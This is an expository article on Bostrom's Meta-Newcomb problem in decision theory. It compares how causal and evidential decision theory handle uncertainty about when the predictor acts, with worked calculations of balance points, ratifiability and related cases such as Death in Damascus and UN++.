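# Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb Problem and Uncertainty About When the Predictor Acts

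## The problem and where it came from

The Meta-Newcomb problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in the journal *Analysis* in 2001 as a variant of Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which someone has predicted your choice and set the payoffs accordingly. In Bostrom's version, you do not know whether the predictor has already acted on a prediction or is waiting to see what you do. One leading theory of rational choice then seems to recommend against whichever option you expect to take.

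### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the original puzzle. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) traces the essay's influence. The puzzle has two boxes, which Bostrom labels A and B. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

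Before you choose, a being whom Bostrom calls Predictor forecasts your choice. He has a superb record of forecasting people's choices. He puts the million in B if he predicts that you will take only B, and leaves B empty if he predicts that you will take both. You know all this. To close a loophole, Nozick added that Predictor also leaves B empty if he foresees that you will let a coin toss or some other random event decide.

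| | Predictor put $1,000,000 in B | Predictor left B empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing starts from the fact that Predictor has already acted. The million is either in box B or not, and your choice can't change that. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so you end up $1,000 better off either way. Decision theorists call this the dominance argument, because one act dominates another when it does better however the world is. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, reports Nozick's illustration of the argument. Suppose the far side of box B is transparent, and a well-wisher sitting there can see whether the money is inside. She hopes you take both boxes whether or not she sees the money.

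The case for one-boxing uses expected value, which you get by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. Craig works through the calculation for a Predictor who is right nine times in ten.

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected payoffs when the predictor's accuracy is 0.5005, so even a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to favour one-boxing. Many readers of *Scientific American* did this calculation after Martin Gardner presented the puzzle there in 1973. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his column to Nozick to reply to their letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. The rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as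 impossible or contradictory.

The probabilities in the expected-value sums are conditional on your act, so 0.9 is the probability that B is full given that you take only B. Nozick thought that relying on such probabilities could lead people badly astray. In his example, a man knows that one of two men was his father. One carried a gene that gives people a bent for scholarship and a disease that kills them in their middle thirties. The other did not. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer graduate school. But choosing it would be evidence that he has the gene, and he very much wants not to have it, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild," since playing baseball will not change who his father was. In Nozick's view, you may set dominance aside only if your act influences the state of the world, not just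 your estimate of it. He thought that dominance still applied to Newcomb's problem, though the case was less clear than that of the two fathers.

Philosophers have since attached a theory of rational choice to each argument. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. It weights each payoff by your credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that you will get it, given that you perform the act. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which most philosophers in the field knew at the time, works this way. The *Preface to this edition* (2016) of *Rational Decision and Causality* describes Nozick's puzzle as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and dominance. Learning that you had taken only B would be very good news, because B would then very probably hold a million dollars. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing.

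Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. It also multiplies probabilities by payoffs. The difference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry explains, is that CDT lets the probabilities depend on the act only so far as the act makes a causal difference. Taking only B does not put money in B, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Its defenders know what this is likely to cost them. Nozick pointed out that the person moved by the dominance argument fully expects to leave with $1,000, and thinks it best to take both boxes anyway. (Some recent two-boxers have given up the dominance argument. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, hold that the causal dominance principle is false and defend two-boxing on other grounds.)

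CDT evaluates choices by their effects, so its advice depends on how the predictor works. Nozick saw that timing alone does not settle the matter. He described a case in which the predictor makes his prediction, you choose, and the money is then put in box B according to the prediction. Your choice does not affect what goes into B, even though it comes before the money is placed. But if the predictor somehow sees what you do, and is no more likely to err than someone standing next to you and watching, then Nozick wrote that there is no problem and you take only B.

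Several of Gardner's correspondents also wanted to know when the prediction was made. If it came after they had started thinking about the puzzle, they would try to decide on one-boxing, and some hoped to switch to both boxes at the last minute. If it came before they had ever considered the puzzle, they would simply take both. In all of these variants the chooser knows when and how the predictor acts, and Bostrom changed the problem by removing that knowledge.

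### Bostrom's case

Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) keeps the boxes, the sums of money and a Predictor with an excellent track record, but you no longer know when the Predictor acts. He may act before you choose, as in the standard problem, and put the million in B if and only if he predicts that you will take only B. Or he may wait until he has seen what you take, and put the million in B if and only if you take only B. In cases like yours, he acts before the choice about half of the time.

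There is also a second forecaster, Metapredictor, with an excellent record of predicting both Predictor's choices and yours. Metapredictor informs you that one of the following is true:

- you take both boxes, and Predictor moves after you choose;
- you take only B, and Predictor has already moved.

You know all of these facts. Which do you choose?

Metapredictor has not told you what you will do or when Predictor moves, but the announcement links the two by ruling out one-boxing with a late move and two-boxing with an early one. If the announcement is true and you take both boxes, Predictor will see you do it, and you will get exactly $1,000. Bostrom gives both forecasters excellent records but does not make either infallible. He also leaves out Nozick's clause about random choices, so it is unclear from the text how an early-moving Predictor treats someone he expects to decide by coin toss.

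Bostrom then describes two reactions. The first comes from "a naïve non-causal decision theorist," who exclaims "Piece of cake!", takes box B and walks off with a million dollars. Bostrom doesn't mention EDT by name, but an evidential theorist would make the same choice. If Predictor moved early, your taking only B is strong evidence that he predicted it and filled the box. If he moves late, your taking only B guarantees that he will fill it. One-boxing is better news in both cases, so the evidential theorist doesn't need to work out which case she is in. Bostrom doesn't explain what is naïve about the non-causal theorist or argue that she chose badly.

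The causal decision theorist has a harder time. Suppose you are one, and you start out inclined to take both boxes.

1. You expect to take both boxes. Given the announcement, Predictor will move late.
2. If he moves late, your choice causes B to be full or empty. Taking only B would bring you a million dollars, so you ought to take only B.
3. Now you expect to take only B. Given the announcement, Predictor has already moved.
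4. If he has already moved, your choice has no effect on what is in B. Taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000, so you ought to take both.
5. You expect to take both boxes again, and you are back at step 1.

Bostrom writes that this goes on "ad infinitum." The individual steps are familiar. Step 4 is the causal theorist's usual answer to Newcomb's problem, and step 2 is the answer nearly everyone gives when the predictor can watch. The trouble arises because the announcement makes your expectation about your own choice evidence about whether that choice affects the money.

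Step 4 also relies on Bostrom's parenthetical assumption that your choice does not affect what is in the box if Predictor moved first. This rules out backward causation, the idea that a present choice might bring about a past prediction. Some of Gardner's correspondents had taken that idea seriously. Anyone who accepts it can easily escape the regress, because your choice would then influence the contents of B whether Predictor moved before or after you, and CDT would recommend one-boxing in both cases.

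The paper is two pages long and ends with the regress, for which Bostrom proposes no solution. He writes cautiously that the causal theorist "seems" to be in for a hard time and that a preliminary decision "seems" to undermine itself. He does not assert that the case refutes CDT or that CDT has no answer to it.

### The dissertation, the book and UN++

Bostrom presented the case before the *Analysis* paper, in an appendix to his London School of Economics doctoral dissertation, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), under the title "A SuperNewcomb problem." The set-up is almost word for word the same, but the dissertation version lacks the cheerful one-boxer and ends the causal theorist's reversals simply with "and so on." It also compares the case with another of Bostrom's thought experiments, UN++, named after the world government in it. He cut this comparison from the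 journal version.

Bostrom restored the comparison when he reprinted the Meta-Newcomb problem as an appendix to "Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption", the ninth chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). There he calls the Meta-Newcomb problem, in a sense, "the opposite" of the problem that UN++ faces. The appendix's first sentence refers to "question 4", but the chapter has no numbered questions. The phrase is left over from the dissertation, where UN++ was Experiment #4.

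UN++ belongs to a discussion of anthropic reasoning, which concerns what you may conclude from your own existence and your place among all observers. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, states the Self-Sampling Assumption, the principle that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, here everyone who will ever have lived. In a dungeon with ninety blue cells and ten red ones, each holding one prisoner who cannot see the outside of the cell, every prisoner should have a credence of 0.9 that his own cell is blue. The principle has stranger results when the total number of people is uncertain. The more people there will ever be, the less likely it is that a random one of them would live as early as you do, so your early position is evidence that the total will be small.

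In the story it is the year 2100, and UN++ is an all-powerful and extremely stable government. Astronomers warn of a series of gamma-ray bursts near enough to damage human settlements, each with a 90 percent chance of happening. UN++ decides that for every burst that occurs, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived by some large factor. If a burst happened, the total population would then be so much larger that it would be far more surprising for the people of 2100 to find themselves so early in history. For a single burst and a factor of 1,000, the odds in favour of the burst start at 9 to 1, and the Self-Sampling Assumption divides them by 1,000, which leaves a credence of just under 1 percent that it will happen. By making the factor large enough, UN++ can become confident that none of the bursts will happen.

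Bostrom uses the story mainly to ask whether the assumption commits anyone to believing in paranormal powers, and he argues that it does not. He also asks whether it would be rational for UN++ to adopt the plan. Non-causal theories recommend it, provided the bursts would be bad enough, because adopting the plan lowers the credence that they will come. For a causal theorist, it depends on what causation is. On many views, a resolution about space colonies has no effect on distant stars even if the bursts fail to arrive, so CDT rejects the plan. On a more permissive view, a long enough run of such coincidences would itself amount to causation. UN++ should then believe that if it adopts the plan, it will have prevented the bursts, and that if it does not, adopting the plan would have achieved nothing.

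UN++ therefore learns whether it has this power only from its own decision, so it can only guess while it deliberates. If it expects to adopt the plan, it has reason to think it has the power, so it should adopt the plan. If it expects to refuse, it has reason to think it lacks the power, so it should refuse. Bostrom calls this a "somewhat degenerate decision problem," in which UN++ should do whatever it initially guesses it will do.

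This case resembles the Meta-Newcomb problem. In both, a causal theorist needs to know whether an act has any influence, and the best available evidence is a forecast of which act the agent will choose. However, the forecast has opposite effects in the two cases.

| Case | What the chooser expects to do | What this suggests about the chooser's influence | What CDT then favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
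| UN++ | Adopt the plan | Adopting it prevents the bursts | Adopting it |
| UN++ | Refuse the plan | Adopting it would do nothing | Refusing it |
| Meta-Newcomb | Take both boxes | The choice determines what is in B | Taking only B |
| Meta-Newcomb | Take only B | The choice has no effect on B | Taking both boxes |

UN++ can settle on either option, but CDT gives it no reason to prefer one settled state to the other. The Meta-Newcomb chooser cannot settle on either, because her decision is self-undermining, meaning that expecting to take either option gives her reason to take the other. Decision theorists already knew of such decisions from Death in Damascus, a puzzle about a man who expects to meet Death in whichever city he flees to. Bostrom's two-page paper does not mention it.

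## How the timing and the announcement affect a causal decision theorist

The causal theorist in Bostrom's regress has much more money to gain by switching in one direction than in the other, yet switches back and forth as though the reasons on each side were equally strong. Switching to B alone looks like a gain of $999,000 if the theorist expects to take both boxes, while switching to both looks like a gain of only $1,000 if the theorist expects to take only B.

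Bostrom gives no arithmetic, though he stipulates enough to do it. PhilArchive lists four later works that cite his paper. One of them, Jack Spencer's *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (2019), names the case among "unstable" decision problems but does its worked calculations for other examples. The numbers that follow come from applying each theory's standard formula to Bostrom's stipulations, not from a published treatment of the case.

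### Three states

Spencer sets the formulas for CDT and EDT side by side. Here a is an act, k is a state, C is your credence and u is the payoff:

- CDT: U(a) = the sum over all states of C(k) × u(a, k)
- EDT: V(a) = the sum over all states of C(k given a) × u(a, k)

Only the credences differ. EDT takes them on the supposition that you perform the act, and CDT takes them as they stand.

CDT gives sensible answers only if your act doesn't affect which state you are in. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She draws a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass" and finds that not studying is more fun in both. The table is misleading because studying affects which column she ends up in. You would make the same mistake in the Meta-Newcomb problem if you used the columns "B is full" and "B is empty". Two-boxing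 beats one-boxing by $1,000 in each column, but if Predictor is waiting to see what you do, your choice determines the column.

The philosopher David Lewis avoided this problem by choosing the states differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his states are "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies completely how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on your present acts. Bostrom's case has three such hypotheses.

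| | Early and full | Early and empty | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Lead of one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$999,000 |

"Late" is a single state, even though B may end up full or empty in it, because the rule that B's contents will match your choice is already in place when you choose. Your choice doesn't affect the timing, because Predictor has either moved or not moved by then.

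Two-boxing does not dominate in this table, so the causal theorist needs to know how likely the states are. Let t be your credence that Predictor moves late. One-boxing gains $999,000 with probability t and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − t, so its lead in causal value is

999,000t − 1,000(1 − t) = 1,000,000t − 1,000 dollars.

The probability that an early box is full doesn't affect which act is better, because it raises or lowers the value of both by the same amount. Suppose t is 0.5. If you are 90 percent sure that an early box would be full, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $451,000. If you are 10 percent sure, the values are $550,000 and $51,000. One-boxing is worth $499,000 more in both cases.

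### Uncertainty about timing alone

Without Metapredictor in the story, Predictor moves early in roughly half of such cases, so t is about 0.5, and CDT recommends one-boxing by the $499,000 just calculated. EDT also recommends one-boxing. If Predictor's forecasts are right nine times in ten, EDT's expected values are $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. The causal theorist's own reason for taking only B is the even chance that doing so will cause the million to be there.

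So uncertainty about when Predictor moves does not by itself produce Bostrom's puzzle. The ordinary disagreement between CDT and EDT arises only when t is below 0.001, where the causal lead of one-boxing is negative. The standard Newcomb problem is the special case in which t is 0 and two-boxing leads by $1,000.

That threshold is low enough to matter for the standard problem too. Someone who suspected, with a credence of only 1 in 500, that the predictor could secretly change the contents of B after seeing her choice would have a causal reason to one-box, worth $1,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rules this out by stipulation. On Neal's conditions, nobody can change the contents once the boxes are filled, and choosers ignore the possibility that they are mistaken about the set-up. Neal also cites a 2004 paper by McKay, who considered cheating as an explanation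 for a perfectly accurate predictor. (A chooser who might be the predictor's simulation of a person is similarly unsure of her influence, and Neal argues that CDT recommends one-boxing to her as well.)

### A perfectly reliable announcement

Metapredictor's announcement changes the calculation by tying t to p, your credence that you will take both boxes. I assume for now that you are certain the announcement is true.

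Say that before you heard it, p was 0.3 and t was 0.5, and you regarded the two matters as unrelated. You would then have had these credences:

| | Predictor moves early | Predictor moves late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You take only B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| You take both boxes | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The announcement eliminates one-boxing with a late move and two-boxing with an early move. That leaves 0.35 for one-boxing with an early move and 0.15 for two-boxing with a late move, which rescale to 0.7 and 0.3. Your credence that you will two-box is still 0.3, but your credence in a late move has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. The same happens from any starting value of p, so after the announcement t equals p. (This relies on Bostrom's stipulation that early and late moves are about equally common. If Predictor usually moved late, the announcement would also make you more confident that you were going to two-box.)

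Putting p in place of t, the causal lead of one-boxing is 1,000,000p − 1,000 dollars.

| Credence that you will two-box (p) | Causal lead of one-boxing |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | $999,000 |
| 0.5 | $499,000 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.0005 | −$500 |
| 0 | −$1,000 |

CDT favours one-boxing when p is above 0.001 and two-boxing when it is below. Bostrom's regress uses only the first and last rows, because his causal theorist becomes certain of performing whichever act looks better at the time.

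A more cautious deliberator need not keep changing her mind. Suppose she starts with p at 0.5. One-boxing is far ahead, so she becomes more confident that she will one-box, and p falls. At 0.01 one-boxing is still $9,000 ahead, so p falls further. If p drops below 0.001, two-boxing is ahead and she has reason to raise p again. Provided she makes smaller adjustments as the lead shrinks, her credence settles at 0.001. This is a deliberative equilibrium, a state of credence about your own choice that further reflection on expected utilities does not change. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* cites a 1982 paper by the philosopher Brian Skyrms as an early discussion of such "deliberation dynamics". She has not yet chosen when her credence settles, though some theories of equilibrium permit either act at that point.

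The equilibrium is an odd place to be. Suppose Predictor is so accurate that if he moves early and you take only B, the box is sure to be full. At p = 0.001, the causal values are:

- One-boxing: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: 0.999 × $1,001,000 + 0.001 × $1,000 = $1,000,000

The agent can also calculate how much money she expects to receive. She has a credence of 0.999 that she will take only B and get $1,000,000, and a credence of 0.001 that she will take both boxes and get $1,000. She therefore expects 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $1,000 = $999,001. She values each of her two options at $1,000,000 but expects to receive $999 less than that.

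The gap comes from the $1,001,000 in the second sum. She would get that amount by taking both boxes after Predictor had filled B, and she is certain that this won't happen, because the announcement rules out taking both boxes when Predictor has already moved. CDT still includes the amount because she is 99.9 percent confident that B already holds a million, and if it does, taking both boxes would get her $1,001,000. The causal value of taking both boxes doesn't depend on whether she will do so in that situation.

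All of this assumes that you can have a credence about what you are about to do, which Isaac Levi denied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent who is still making up her mind has no degree of belief about which act she will perform. James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, replied that she may legitimately have one, and that the theory doesn't need it anyway. Joyce's second point holds for the standard Newcomb problem, where two-boxing leads by $1,000 whatever you expect to do. It doesn't help here, because once you trust the announcement, your credence in a late move has to match your credence in two-boxing. But Levi's view doesn't support Bostrom's regress either, because the regress starts with a belief about your own choice. Spencer and Wells side with Joyce.

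The balance point also depends on what Metapredictor can foresee. Neal makes a related point about choosers who randomise. Suppose half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. If the predictor knows each person's group but not how the randomising will come out, he will be right 80 percent of the time. Yet someone who knows she is in the first group knows that he has predicted one-boxing and will be wrong if she two-boxes.

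Suppose Metapredictor could see that you were at the balance point, p = 0.001, but not what you would finally choose. He would forecast one-boxing, find that Predictor had already moved, and make his announcement on that basis. He would be right 999 times in 1,000. But you could work out that Predictor had moved early whatever you went on to do, so t would be 0 and you would have a reason to leave the balance point. The equilibrium therefore requires a Metapredictor who foresees the act itself, however you come to perform it.

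### The evidential calculation

The evidential theorist doesn't need p, because with a perfect announcement, supposing that she performs an act also fixes the timing. If Predictor's forecasts are accurate, her values are:

- One-boxing: $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: $1,000

EDT would still recommend one-boxing if Predictor were much less accurate. If he forecasts one-boxers correctly nine times in ten, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is still worth exactly $1,000. Because the announcement has removed any chance of getting the million and the thousand together, EDT would recommend one-boxing even if an early-moving Predictor foresaw it only slightly more than once in a thousand times. The threshold in the standard problem was 50.05 percent accuracy.

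You don't know which choice would prove Metapredictor wrong, because he doesn't reveal whether Predictor has already moved. One-boxing makes the announcement true if Predictor has moved and false if he hasn't, while two-boxing does the reverse. Neal describes a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, so a person can make it impossible for the predictor to be right about her. She does this by taking both boxes if she sees the million and only one if she sees that the box is empty. Metapredictor has to be right about both your choice and the timing, but he doesn't have to influence either.

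### A fallible Metapredictor

Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear how certain you should be that the announcement is true. He writes that Metapredictor "informs" you of it, a word we normally use only for truths. But Metapredictor's excellent track record may include some mistakes.

Suppose that the announcement is 99 percent reliable whichever act you choose. If you take both boxes, there is then a 0.99 chance that Predictor moves late. If you take only B, there is still a 0.01 chance that he does. Your overall credence in a late move is

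t = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p.

The probability that Predictor is still waiting never falls below 0.01. The causal lead of one-boxing becomes 9,000 + 980,000p dollars, so one-boxing is at least $9,000 ahead whatever you expect to do. The regress breaks at the step where you expect to take only B and conclude that you may as well take both. Taking both would very probably gain you $1,000, but there is a 1 percent chance that Predictor is still waiting and that it would cost you $999,000. One-boxing is now ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best if you suppose you have decided on it.

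The reliability of the announcement affects how to classify the case. Spencer calls a decision problem stable if some option has the highest causal value both on your present credences and on those you would have supposing that you choose it. If the announcement is perfectly reliable, neither option meets this condition. If it is 99 percent reliable, one-boxing does, and the problem is stable. Spencer classes the Meta-Newcomb problem as unstable, which requires the chance that Predictor moves late when you take only B to be below 0.001. Metapredictor must therefore be more than 99.9 percent reliable.

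That is a lot to infer from a track record. A forecaster who errs once in every thousand cases has about a 37 percent chance of getting a thousand in a row right, so even a perfect record of that length would leave room for the doubt that resolves the puzzle. The chance falls to 5 percent only at about 3,000 cases. The record must also apply to you. Neal observes that if a predictor is right 90 percent of the time, you might reasonably think some unusual trait makes you an exception, but that this is harder to believe if he is right 99.99 percent of the time. In Bostrom's case, though, a causal theorist can settle on one-boxing if she thinks there is even slightly more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that Metapredictor is wrong about people like her.

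The instability returns at lower reliability if box A holds more money. Put $100,000 in it, and keep the announcement 99 percent reliable. Each early state now favours two-boxing by $100,000, and the causal lead of one-boxing is

1,000,000t − 100,000 = 980,000p − 90,000 dollars.

If you are sure that you will take only B, CDT values two-boxing at $90,000 more than one-boxing. If you are sure that you will take both, it values one-boxing at $890,000 more. The two options are equal when p, your credence that you will take both, is 90,000/980,000, or about 0.092. EDT still favors one-boxing, which it values at $1,000,000 with an accurate Predictor, compared with $100,000 for two-boxing.

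With a in box A, M as the prize in box B, and an announcement of reliability m (above one half), the balance point is

p = (a/M − (1 − m)) / (2m − 1).

There is instability only when this falls between 0 and 1. When a is smaller than half of M, that requires the chance of a mistaken announcement, 1 − m, to be less than a/M. Metapredictor must therefore be more than 99.9 percent reliable with $1,000 in box A, but only more than 90 percent reliable with $100,000. Writers on the standard problem sometimes use a smaller ratio between the prizes too. Neal suggests they usually do this to make it more plausible that a chooser values money in proportion to its amount. At ten to one, EDT recommends one-boxing in the standard problem only if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, instead of 0.5005. The same change makes Bostrom's problem easier to set up, because the causal theorist's regress can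 then occur even if Metapredictor is wrong one time in twelve.

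## What theories of unstable decisions recommend

Spencer says that his theory recommends one-boxing in the Meta-Newcomb problem. He treats that as the right answer and counts the case as evidence against CDT. He does not show the calculation, but his definitions are enough to reconstruct it.

Spencer denies that one formula determines what is rational in every decision. In his view, a formula can guide you only if some option it ranks best still ranks best once you expect to take it. CDT's formula passes this test in Newcomb's problem but fails it in Bostrom's if the announcement is reliable enough. When CDT's formula fails, Spencer holds that you should follow the first formula that passes in a series running from CDT to EDT. The states in CDT's formula specify everything in the past that you cannot affect. Each later formula leaves a little more of the recent past out of its states and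 uses your credences given the act instead. The last formula's states specify nothing, which makes it EDT.

Suppose Predictor settled his schedule before he made any prediction. Some formula in the series then specifies whether he moves early or late, but not what he predicted. By this formula, if he moves early, one-boxing is worth about $1,000,000, because it is evidence that he predicted it, and two-boxing is worth about $1,000. The amounts are the same if he moves late. (The announcement has to be slightly less than certain, or two-boxing after an early move would have zero probability and no defined value.) One-boxing is about $999,000 ahead in both cases, so it stays ahead when you suppose that you will one-box. Spencer adds in a footnote that if you are unsure when a prediction was made, the verdict may change gradually along the series instead of all at once.

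A simpler rule is to use CDT where it is stable and EDT everywhere else. That rule also recommends one-boxing here. Spencer rejects it because of his own example, the Meta-Frustrater, which also has two levels of predictor. You point at one of two boxes with either hand and get what is inside, plus $5 if you use your right hand. A minion has predicted which box you would point at and put $100 in the other. The Meta-Frustrater chose the minion by predicting which hand you would use. If he predicted your right hand, he sent a minion who is right 90 percent of the time. If he predicted your left, he sent one who is right half the time.

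EDT assigns a value of $50 to pointing with the left hand and $15 to pointing with the right. But pointing with the right hand is worth $5 more whichever minion you face, so Spencer thinks someone who points with the left is only arranging to receive good news. A similar objection to one-boxing fails in the Meta-Newcomb problem, because one-boxing is still better when you hold Predictor's schedule fixed.

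Spencer and Wells only mention Bostrom's case, in a footnote listing purported counterexamples to CDT that inspired their own case, Frustrater. In Frustrater, you can take either an envelope holding $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them, with the money placed to thwart you. The causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth more than the envelope, yet Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope.

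PhilArchive lists two other works that cite Bostrom. Kenny Easwaran's 2019 paper classifies Newcomb-like problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure that links acts to states. Bostrom's chooser does not know which causal structure she faces. *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes* (Briggs 2010) compares EDT and CDT with Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which judges an act against its alternatives.

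The verdicts that follow for other theories are applications of their published definitions. Their authors did not give them for Bostrom's case.

### Death in Damascus and the psychopath button

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the Death in Damascus problem in 1978. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death works from an appointment book that names the city where each person will die. The book is made up weeks ahead from very reliable predictions. If the man expects to flee to Aleppo, he has reason to think the book names Aleppo, so he would do better to stay, but if he expects to stay, he would do better to flee.

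In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow calls a choice between two options self-frustrating if you know that, whichever you choose, the other would have been better. The Meta-Newcomb problem fits this definition when the announcement is certain to be true, because taking only B forgoes $1,000 and taking both boxes forgoes $999,000.

Unlike the two cities, though, the two options here are not equally bad news. With an accurate Predictor, their causal values are:

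| | If you are sure you will take only B | If you are sure you will take both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is worth a million whatever you expect to do, and only the value of two-boxing depends on what you expect. This makes the case closer to the examples that Andy Egan published in 2007 as objections to CDT. In the best known, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press. As long as he thinks he is not a psychopath, CDT favours pressing. Once he expects to press, it favours not pressing. Egan thought pressing was plainly irrational.

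If Paul does not press the button, his life stays as it is, whether or not he is a psychopath. One-boxing is the corresponding safe option in Bostrom's case, while two-boxing risks losing $999,000 to gain $1,000. Anyone who agrees with Egan that Paul should not press the button has a similar reason to take only B.

### Following your present credences

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Brad Armendt replies to Egan with a companion example. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and does not expect to shoot, but most people who do shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. Given her initial beliefs, CDT recommends shooting. Egan objects that she can confidently expect shooting to turn out worse.

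Armendt answers that she expects this only after a step of deliberation has led her to believe that she will shoot, and CDT then recommends refraining. He argues that Egan mistakenly holds CDT to a recommendation based on beliefs she no longer has. The recommendation changes as she gains new information, just as an adviser's would as relevant reports came in. Deliberation may stop because the agent is tired, busy or in equilibrium, and the rational act is whichever has the highest causal value when it stops.

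On this view, a Meta-Newcomb chooser should one-box if, when she acts, her credence that she will two-box is above the balance point of 0.001. After brief thought, most people's credence would be far above that, so Armendt's version of CDT would recommend one-boxing and they would get a million dollars. It recommends two-boxing only to someone who is more than 99.9 percent confident that she won't do it, so she would surprise herself by following the advice. Spencer and Wells would deny that the theory guides her at all, because she cannot be confident both of what she will do and that it is the best thing to do.

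In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow calls a permission "fickle" if you lose it by using it, and objects that such a permission is no real permission. CDT's permission to two-box is fickle because it lapses as soon as you become confident that you will two-box. Neal worries instead that when a procedure lets initial beliefs settle a decision, those beliefs may rest on very little thought. Armendt can accept both descriptions, because he holds only that each recommendation is right for the beliefs you have when you receive it. He also points out that further deliberation has drawbacks.

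### Ratifiable acts

Ratificationists want an act that still looks best on the supposition that you have decided on it. When the announcement is perfect, neither one-boxing nor two-boxing meets this condition. In one version of the view, you may never choose an unratifiable act, so neither option is permissible. Spencer and Wells call this version "principled" ratificationism and reject it because of cases like the Frustrater, where no option is ratifiable but taking the envelope still seems right.

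The less strict version of ratificationism recommends a ratifiable act if there is one and otherwise applies a second standard. In Richard Jeffrey's theory that standard is EDT, so it recommends one-boxing. Other ratificationists use causal value, which depends on the agent's current credences, so Bostrom's regress returns.

Choosing randomly between the two acts might still be ratifiable. Harper proposed this for Death in Damascus, where tossing a fair coin between the cities works unless Death punishes coin-tossers. Here, the equivalent would be a device that selects two-boxing one time in a thousand. It would work only if Predictor tolerated randomisers and Metapredictor foresaw the device's outcome. Armendt warns against claiming to solve a problem by adding options to it.

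Ratifiability may also matter less than ratificationists think. In Three Shells, an example adapted from Brian Skyrms, a reliable predictor has set the contents of three shells.

| Prediction | Shell A | Shell B | Shell C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You choose A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| You choose B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| You choose C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only A is ratifiable. But someone who is confident that she will not choose A should think that A is empty and that B and C hold at least $9 each. Spencer concludes that being ratifiable does not by itself make an act better. His criticism does not affect Jeffrey's verdict on the perfect announcement, where no act is ratifiable and EDT alone determines the verdict.

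### Equilibrium and the $1,000

Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce all use the idea of equilibrium, the point where deliberation settles. Skyrms models deliberators who "seek the good", raising their credence in an act only when it looks better than what they currently expect. Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at equilibrium and treats the earlier stages of deliberation as only an aid to the imagination. Joyce argues that you should use all free information before you act, including what you learn by noticing your own inclinations, and that doing so takes you to equilibrium.

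These differences can matter when a decision has several equilibria. Gallow notes that Skyrms's and Joyce's advice can then depend on your starting credences, while Arntzenius recommends only acts with positive probability in one of the best equilibria. The Meta-Newcomb problem has only one equilibrium, the 0.001 balance point.

Gallow's sample equilibrium theory permits any act that has positive probability at some equilibrium. Both acts do here, so the theory permits two-boxing. Joyce would have you pick between the tied options. Arntzenius would have you perform the mixed act, which here means two-boxing with probability 0.001. If Metapredictor is at most 99.9 percent reliable, the equilibrium moves to certainty of one-boxing, and two-boxing is no longer permissible.

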